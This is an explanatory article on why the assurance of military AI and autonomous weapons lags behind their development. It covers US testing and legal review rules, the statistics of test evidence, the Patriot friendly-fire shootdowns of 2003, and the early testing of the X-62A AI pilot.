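# Why the Assurance of Military AI Weapons Lags Behind Their Development, and Why Assessing Them Takes Several Disciplines

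## What it means to assure a weapon, and how its autonomy varies

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Airlines and nuclear operators depend on it, as do armed forces, which need to know before a battle whether a missile will go where its crew aims it, whether the crew can stop it, and whether they can use it lawfully. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes such confidence harder to reach, and militaries are adopting it quickly. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War under a September 2025 executive order; Congressional Research Service, 2026) is building more than 300 projects with AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The assurance gap is the difference between what a fielded system does, or what troops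 use it for, and what evidence has shown about it.

The technical part of the work is called TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Testing produces measurements, and evaluation means judging what they show. Verification means checking that a system's makers built it to the specification, while validation means checking that it serves its real purpose. For example, a specification might require a missile seeker to recognise a certain tank in 95% of test images. If the seeker reaches 96%, it passes verification. But if crews then find that it also homes in on burnt-out hulls of the same tank, it fails validation, because the specification left out something the crews needed.

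### From requirement to fielding

In the United States, a conventional weapon starts as a requirement, in which a military service states something its units must be able to do, such as stopping a tank at four kilometres. Senior officers approve the requirement, and a programme office turns it into a specification and hires a contractor to design the weapon. At Milestone B, a senior acquisition official called the milestone decision authority approves the programme for formal development. The same authority later approves production.

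The programme office also writes the master plan for testing, which includes the thresholds the weapon has to meet. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the two phases that follow. In developmental test, engineers check components, software and then the whole system against the contract. In operational test, representative crews use the complete weapon in conditions as close as possible to combat, and independent evaluators judge whether it can do its mission. A weapon that fails operational test goes back to developmental test, and one that passes can go to units. The service declares initial operating capability once a regular unit can use the weapon effectively. It declares full operational capability, often several years later, once the weapon has performed all its missions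 in its various environments. For major programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official outside the services, has to approve the operational test plan.

In a separate check, called a legal weapons review, lawyers determine whether the armed forces could use the weapon lawfully at all. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare in this way. The United States never ratified the protocol but has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026). Lawyers from the service buying the weapon sign the review. They assess the weapon under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. This law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain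 from attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage (proportionality), and take feasible precautions.

Lawyers can assess a rifle bullet mostly from its design, but they need test results to assess software that classifies vehicles. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, describes a surveillance system that watches a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. Whether the system can help a commander respect distinction depends on how it performs across thousands of such ambiguous scenes, which cannot be determined from its design. Callahan works for Scale AI, which evaluates AI models, so he has an interest in more testing. But Wood and Hamilton, who want faster reviews, also observe that the legal review and the Pentagon's policy review of autonomous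 weapons draw on the same evidence as test and evaluation, so late or insufficient testing weakens the legal judgement too.

The time for producing that evidence is shrinking in at least one field, counter-drone weapons. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on these weapons, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. Under the memorandum, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the required information. Officials are to issue interim approvals where testing indicates low or manageable risk, and the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. People can usually see a material change in hardware, but a small update can be material in learned software, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a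 programmer wrote.

### Degrees of autonomy

Most of the systems that militaries use fit one of four arrangements. Decision-support software, such as the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began by picking out objects in drone video, finds, ranks or recommends targets, and a person decides what to do about them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A soldier with a Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, locks its seeker on to one tank and fires, and the missile then homes in by itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets while a person watches and can stop it. In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on warships detects an incoming missile with its radar and fires without a further order. The fourth arrangement is an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises after launch. Israel's Harpy flies to an area, circles until it detects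 an enemy radar's signal, and dives on the radar.

Writers often sort these arrangements by whether a human is in, on or out of "the loop". Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cautions that these are not agreed legal classes, and the Pentagon's use of them is changing. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

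Autonomy is a property of a weapon's individual functions more than of a class of weapons. Navigating, searching, tracking, identifying, choosing a target and timing the shot are separate tasks, and software can do any of them while people do the rest. A drone that flies itself but waits for its pilot's order to fire is not an autonomous weapon. Even for semi-autonomous weapons, the main US rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires only that a person select the targets. The weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile.

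The directive also lets an operator select a group, but it must be a particular one, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks rather than a model of tank. So a missile sent after one column is semi-autonomous, while the same missile with the same code is autonomous if it is sent to attack any tank of that model in a given area. For missiles that lock on only after launch, the label depends on tactics, because crews have to launch so that the seeker, when it switches on, most probably has only the selected targets in view. If the column has driven on and a bus has taken its place, the basis for calling the weapon semi-autonomous is gone, even though the seeker's software is the same as it was in the test. Some proposals for assessing weapons therefore start from an inventory of autonomous functions instead of a single label.

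Autonomous weapons are neither new nor peculiar to AI. The Pentagon defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) applies this definition to anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, all of which are decades old. Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much narrower definition in 2017, reserving the word for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition serves a political aim and covers almost nothing that exists. The broader definition is more useful for assurance, since people also have to show that simple autonomous weapons work.

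### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, and its current text dates from January 2023. It sets standards for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires an additional review by senior officials for some of them. It does not ban any weapons, although an analysis in Lawfare describes a widespread belief, inside and outside the Pentagon, that it does.

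The standards require designers to build each weapon so that commanders and crews can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The glossary does not define that phrase, so whoever approves a weapon must decide what level is appropriate. Rigorous verification and validation and realistic tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts, and that it will complete its attacks within the time and area its operators intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. Lawyers must also review every such weapon.

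The additional review happens twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon together with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. In the first review, the officials check from the design and plans whether the weapon allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to non-targets, whether someone has planned adequate tests, and whether lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second, they check results. Tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including likely enemy actions, and programmers must have shown they can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Someone must also be watching for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

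The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review, as well as operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or unmanned vehicles against materiel targets such as incoming missiles. A Javelin or a Phalanx would therefore not need the review, but a new Harpy would. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to mines or to systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, the latter include stand-alone software that recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

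It is hard for outsiders to establish how often the process has been carried out, and so to judge how the rule is applied. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense (2023) wrote that this could be because no proposed weapon had met the conditions or because officials had granted waivers. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department had still disclosed little about which weapons had gone through the process.

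On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could compress testing and lead to friendly-fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might deliberately provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to a Washington Post report that the Russian-language outlet RTVI relayed in *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a Thousand Cuts"), so the 2023 text was still in force then.

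No existing treaty could substitute for it. According to the same report, American and Russian diplomats removed from a UN draft on autonomous weapons the requirements that such systems work predictably and reliably and that a human check the targets AI selects. The conference that received the draft ended in November 2026 with an agreement to continue working for two more years. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that this fell short of the negotiations on binding rules that the UN and many countries had asked for.

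### Claim, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured document that sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that links the two. The argument is needed because test reports, legal opinions and training records are not enough by themselves to support a judgement.

An imaginary drone with a small warhead attacks armoured vehicles that an operator has marked on a screen. The claim might be that, with trained operators and software version 4, in open country and daylight, the drone hits something other than the marked vehicle in fewer than 1 launch in 100. The evidence is 299 launches without a wrong hit, together with the seeker's logs and the crews' training records. The argument is that these launches support the claim because the test team drew terrain, light and traffic at random from the stated conditions, ordinary crews launched the drones, and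 every drone ran version 4.

Laying out the case this way lets reviewers challenge each step. If they find in the logs that half the drones ran version 3, less of the evidence applies. If every target stood alone in an empty field, the evidence may be accurate, but the argument linking it to the claim fails. The wording of the claim also marks the operating envelope, the range of conditions within which someone has shown the system to work, which here excludes night, towns and version 5.

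Engineers cannot supply the whole case alone. The directive's definition of failure includes human error, poor interaction between operator and machine, jamming and decoys, as well as malfunctions and coding errors. To support a claim that an operator can stop an attack in time, human-factors specialists need to run trials with tired people at real consoles. A claim about lawful use needs a lawyer who understands what the trials measured.

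### What a clean test record proves

The number 299 comes from a short calculation. Let p be the chance that the weapon fails in any one trial. If trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A weapon with a high failure rate would rarely manage a long clean run, so a clean run rules out high rates. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run that good would have only a 5% chance:

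(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact formula gives 298.1 for p = 0.01 and 2,994.2 for p = 0.001, so the required numbers of trials are 299 and 2,995.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
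|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

A weapon that fails one time in four could still fire successfully ten times in a row at a demonstration. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, or 473 if the test plan allows one. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes about ten times as many trials to show, so a rate below 0.1% requires 2,995 trials with no failures. If each missile costs a million dollars, those launches cost about three billion dollars. Testers therefore turn to simulation, but then they have to show that the simulator resembles the real world.

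The same demand applies to live trials, because the formula holds only if each trial has the same chance of failure as a use in war. Suppose our drone never fails in clear weather but fails one time in five in snow, and the testers fly it 299 times in clear weather. They conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. In a war where one flight in ten meets snow, the true rate is 2%, twice the supposed limit. If the testers had flown in that war's mix of weather, their chance of seeing no failures in 299 flights would have been about 1 in 400. The trials must also be independent, and 299 passes over the same truck on the same afternoon provide far less evidence than 299 independent trials.

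This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) says that valid performance measurements depend on data that represent the conditions of deployment, and that only simulation can provide data on situations that have not yet occurred. The Academies' chapter on Air Force testing treats it as certain that deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training and behave in unanticipated ways.

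Physics helps engineers predict how conventional weapons will behave in new conditions. If a missile flies properly at 10 and at 30 degrees below zero, aerodynamics and chemistry give them good reason to expect the same at 20 below. Learned systems, however, often change their behaviour chaotically after small variations in input, and no underlying theory allows testers to interpolate between the points they have tried, as the Pentagon's developmental testing office explains in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Pentagon by the Institute for Defense Analyses, traces part of the difficulty to secrecy. Testers who cannot inspect a system's reasoning have no basis for inferring what it will do in an untested case, it says, and manufacturers' proprietary claims had already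 turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes. Porter and colleagues want the Pentagon to acquire rights to the decision software. That would help most with programs whose logic people can read, and less with a neural network of many millions of learned numbers.

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to retrain the model on fresh data from the field, but this produces a new version that someone has to evaluate again. Strictly, the count of clean trials goes back to zero. Testers can reuse some of the old evidence if they can argue that little has changed, but that argument is weak for learned software, for the reason just given. Wood and Hamilton observe that the testing a review requires can take longer than a company needs to produce the next version. The directive requires software that programmers can change rapidly, but also requires tests of whatever they change.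 Lundgren and Wood think the necessary testing is almost certainly impossible for weapons that would keep learning during use. The assumption that trials are comparable is even harder to defend for AI agents, which work out their own sequence of steps.

Monitoring after fielding could at least reveal when conditions have drifted from those of the test, but practice is uneven. When the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, surveyed officials on 10 Pentagon AI projects, those on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, KJZZ reported in October 2026. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this.

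Porter and colleagues suggest gathering evidence while a system is in use, through a process modelled on the training of hospital doctors. The military would field the system's least risky capability first, under supervision, and have the system record what it would have done with the riskier ones. Testers would compare those records with what good operators did, and supervisors would loosen control step by step. This answers the objection about snow, because the trials take place in real conditions. But the method needs time and a fairly stable opponent.

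Opponents, unlike the weather, study a weapon in order to defeat it, so their behavior seldom stays the same. If a camouflage pattern fools the seeker once, it will soon be on every vehicle, and a failure that was rare in the trials will become normal. This means there is no fixed failure rate for the trials to estimate. Porter and colleagues propose that testers instead compare how quickly an adversary can find a way to exploit the system with how quickly the system's owners can find and field a counter.

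## The Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot air defence crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. Between the two incidents, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The published inquiries do not attribute any of these incidents to enemy deception. Patriot's software followed rules written by programmers rather than learned from data.

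### How Patriot classified tracks and divided the work

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, which is a van where two people run the engagement. The radar follows each object in the sky, and the computer classifies the object's track by comparing it with stored criteria. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, these criteria include the object's flight profile and whether it answers an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal. The battery sends this coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers it. Missiles carry no transponder, so the computer counts the lack of a reply as one sign of a missile, but an aircraft with a broken transponder also fails to reply.

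*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes in which crews could run the system. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the computer handles much of the engagement, but the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's current terms, like the Phalanx gun. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement.

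A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft of both sides fly and tracks are more ambiguous. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

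Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an interception. The Army came home confident in the result, although there had been warnings. Hawley heard of close calls with friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, because its computer had lost timing precision after running for a long time. Specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on for so long.

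### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

In 2003, Patriot was meant to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at 17,938 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it. The battery's display had shown the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the Patriot crew, and an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge had brought no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The missile instantly killed both airmen, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* identifies as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David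 Williams.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time for the decision at less than 10 seconds. His figure and the British board's may cover different parts of the sequence. The British board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, but Hawley's team had also read the investigators' documents.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, that its crew did not know about. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the battery did not have the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The British board thought that with a better picture,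 the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar, according to Central Command, the US headquarters for the war, in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was injured because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, an official said in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003). The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot did the right thing. The historian Benjamin Lambeth,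 quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, wrote that more than a few other crews had to manoeuvre hard and call radar planes for help to get a Patriot to break its lock.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They ordered units to leave the system in automatic mode but keep launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, near Karbala, the system reported a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the battalion command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot in the rush.

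Hawley writes that the supposed ballistic missile was a false track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. When the interceptor switched on its own seeker, it detected an F/A-18 that happened to be there, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, had named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns.

Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook White's aircraft for a missile and told the command post, which also designated the aircraft a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the others seem more certain, and the command post ordered two launches. The summary does not explain how operators confused an aircraft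 with a much faster missile. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes, so it remains unclear which account is right.

### A fault between working radars

Interference could explain how a false missile appears. In Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the MIT professor Theodore Postol sets out a mechanism involving two similar radars that track the same aircraft. A radar calculates distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. Suppose a second radar sends its pulse a time dt later, and this pulse travels a distance dR further on its way off the aircraft to the first radar. If the first radar takes it for its own echo, its estimate of the total path is wrong by

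dL = c·dt + dR

where c is the speed of light. The estimated distance to the object is wrong by half of that, dL/2. With a delay of a tenth of a millisecond and no difference in path, a "ghost" appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. As the delay and the path change, the ghost moves.

Postol called this an informed guess, but Ding likewise reports that Patriot radars close together produced false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. Each radar could pass its own tests despite this fault, because it arises only when both operate. In Central Command's account, the operators were reassured because two batteries' reports agreed. The fault would make that agreement weaker evidence, since the reports are independent only if the batteries' errors have separate causes.

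The launcher rule failed in a similar way. Keeping the launchers on standby was a precaution, and automatic mode kept the system ready for fast missiles. Together, they meant that an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. Engineers who knew the software could have predicted this, but only if someone had asked them to check the new procedure as well as the equipment.

### Which causes each inquiry found

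The British board examined only the Tornado shootdown. The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war. Hawley's team studied both shootdowns at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre.

| Cause | Ministry of Defence | Defense Science Board | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification rules | Criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were too broad for Iraq | Software was a poor match for the conditions | Tests had shown misclassification, but nobody fully fixed it |
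| Identification equipment | Tornado's IFF had a fault; battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly | Not a main finding |
| Links between units | Battery lacked the wider air picture | Patriot, radar aircraft and ships shared too little data | Crews and command posts lacked awareness of the situation |
| Crew training | Too little on Iraqi weapons and false alarms | Operators learned to trust the software | Rote drills instead of judgement |
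| Trust in the machine | Doctrine favoured firing early and trusting the system | Operation was largely automatic | Army culture encouraged uncritical trust |

The British board found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it counted those rules among the causes, along with aircraft routes that ignored the positions of Patriot batteries and misleading instructions for flying without IFF. Central Command's more lenient inquiry attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

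### Supervising a machine that is usually right

The Defense Science Board also pointed to a statistical problem. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005%, but because there were so few real targets, those two made up 18% of the 11 engagements. If Patriot had engaged 1,000 Iraqi missiles, the same two errors would have been 0.2% of engagements. Many sorties never came near a Patriot, so the error rate for aircraft actually at risk was higher. Still, the calculation shows why a system designed for heavy missile attacks can be dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

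Crews had to catch these rare errors. Vane described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He complained of a lack of vigilance and too much trust in the machine. Psychologists call the second problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Hawley thinks the job itself requires something people do badly, which is staying alert for long periods while nothing happens. Each day without an error gives them more reason to trust the machine and no practice in overruling it. When an alarm comes, they first have to work out what is going on, with the machine's label already on the screen. Better automation makes this harder in one respect, because operators see fewer errors. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. People who check AI-recommended targets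 or supervise AI agents face the same difficulty.

Automation bias explains only part of what happened. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado knew that an IFF challenge had gone unanswered, which was consistent with the system's classification of the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. They had no data link for checking the classification further, and if it was correct, waiting could have killed them. Training on false alarms might have made them wait, but a more sceptical crew would still have lacked information.

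Giving people more control, as the Defense Science Board recommended, is not enough either. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, Ding writes, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display had no indicator for the rate of climb, so operators had to compare readings in their heads during combat. An engineer with combat experience had argued for such an indicator during development, without success. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and finds that an organisation's doctrine, training and certification can also build automation bias into the way people use such systems.

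### Why testing did not prevent the shootdowns

Testers had found several of the faults. Hawley reviewed two decades of records and found that Patriot had misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests. According to the military analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding cites, testers had also identified the risk that the system would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Nobody corrected the problem or told operators about it in training. Mode 4 IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this never led to a robust fix.

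The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's classification errors, but Hawley writes that no test ever verified this. In an assurance case, that assumption would be a step in the argument with no supporting evidence.

The Army did have specialists for such questions in its human-factors programme, MANPRINT, which began in the mid-1980s, after the first Patriots were in service. Its staff assessed controls and display symbols and gave questionnaires to experienced users. These methods suited a system that people operated by hand, but the methods changed little as crews came to supervise a computer instead. Users who do not know a system's weaknesses cannot report them in a questionnaire. When tests did show poor human performance, officials usually called it a training problem to fix later, and in most cases nobody fixed it.

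Army procedure required a programme manager to produce a plan for correcting any fault in equipment, and an independent evaluator followed the plan's progress. The procedure had no such requirement for faults in training, and the evaluator of a later Patriot test judged that he had no authority to demand a plan from the commands responsible.

Faults also came to light late, because operational tests take place when a design is nearly finished and changes are expensive. Hawley recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect could alter its settings by landing on it. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding considers the late involvement of users the main cause of the shootdowns. He contrasts this view with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact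 in complex ways and leave little time to react. Ding accepts that the theory fits the ghost tracks fairly well. But pilots and operators already knew about most of Patriot's identification problems, so he thinks the Army could have prevented more than the theory implies.

Hawley himself applies Perrow's term to Patriot, although he too believes people could have foreseen the errors. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army against relying on the automatic mode. By his account, one of the Army's investigators later told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened. He did not publish a version of the paper until 2005, after the shootdowns. He also concedes that researchers in his field can predict the kinds of errors much better than their number or timing.

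Testers could hardly have discovered the danger just by counting flights. By the rule of three, they would need about 61,500 flights without a mistaken shot to show that the rate was below the wartime average of 1 in 20,500 sorties. That is 1.5 times as many flights as the coalition flew in the war. They could have learned more from fewer trials that deliberately combined difficult conditions, such as a silent transponder, a missing data link, overlapping radars and a tired crew.

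### The missile record and what changed

Patriot also defended coalition forces against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, and the board called the missile defence "a substantial success". Crews chose not to fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were heading, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

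The record is encouraging but small. Even nine successes in nine attempts would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 28%. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, pointed out in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) that none of the targets was a Scud and that Patriot could not deal with low-flying cruise missiles. In reply to part of this criticism, the Defense Science Board conceded that the Iraqi missiles were slow, but said that their short range and the need to intercept them high up, in case they carried chemical warheads, made the task harder.

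Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode, because operators who insist on approving each step may be overwhelmed if many missiles arrive at once. The restrictions that followed the second shootdown created a similar risk. The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence and required specific permission for every shot, which ballistic missiles often leave too little time to obtain. The rule was never really tested, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

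According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), the Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement but does not put the launchers on standby. The Army also increased command posts' oversight of crews and used cases like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the computer's classifications. For the Tornado, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check with a control authority after each take-off.

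Training changed less than the equipment. Courses did not get much longer, and the Army kept moving operators to other posts before they became experts. In 2006 it tested new software meant to correct the faults of 2003, and crews again fired on simulated friendly aircraft far too often. Hawley reports that those who asked to release the software mostly ignored these results, and that his team came under heavy pressure to support the request. After a later test, the Pentagon's testing director, Michael Gilmore, concluded that Patriot operators needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

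Weak links between units and poor identification equipment have also persisted outside the Patriot force. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a data link had failed that evening, and the ship had trained little with the carrier whose aircraft it was protecting. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship's identification systems had been breaking down 11 times a day on average.

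## The X-62A: testing an AI pilot in a fighter aircraft

Patriot's testers found faults that nobody fixed. When the US Air Force began flying AI pilots in December 2022, by contrast, engineers could correct a fault and fly the new version within hours. They used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 on which the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California has tested flight control systems for more than two decades. In 2022 the Air Force gave it enough computing power to run machine-learning models.

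The AI came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). ACE used dogfighting, in which two aircraft manoeuvre at close range for a gun shot, as a hard problem for practising how to test autonomy in general. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, makes this point in Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), an Air Force release, saying that people who see only an aircraft that can dogfight have missed the purpose.

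### Training in simulation

ACE's agents, the programs that flew the aircraft, were trained by reinforcement learning. An agent flies a simulated F-16 and tries control inputs. The training program raises the agent's score when the inputs lead to a result the designers want, such as a good firing position, and lowers it when they lead to a crash or a loss. The training program then adjusts the agent's neural network to make high-scoring inputs more likely. ACE's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the agents went through "billions" of simulations.

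Such an agent can learn only from what the score and the simulator contain. ACE's agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulator did not enforce the aircraft's structural limits, so an agent could win with a manoeuvre that would have broken a real F-16. Engineers added those limits before the first flights.

Shield AI, one of the companies involved, described its entry requirements in *Autonomy for the World*. Its agents had to win more than 90% of the simulated fights they began in an attacking position and lose fewer than 10% of those they began on the defensive. The company also measured how smoothly the agents used the controls and how accurately they fired. Engineers then ran the agents on real aircraft hardware before anyone flew with them. Shield AI sells this software, but its account is more candid than the official ones about what went wrong in the air.

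### How run-time assurance works

Nobody could prove that the neural networks were safe. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the Pentagon acknowledged that the flights took place before formal verification methods existed for AI-based autonomy. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program always meets its requirements. Without such a proof, the team relied on run-time assurance, in which a simple system supervises a complicated one while it operates.

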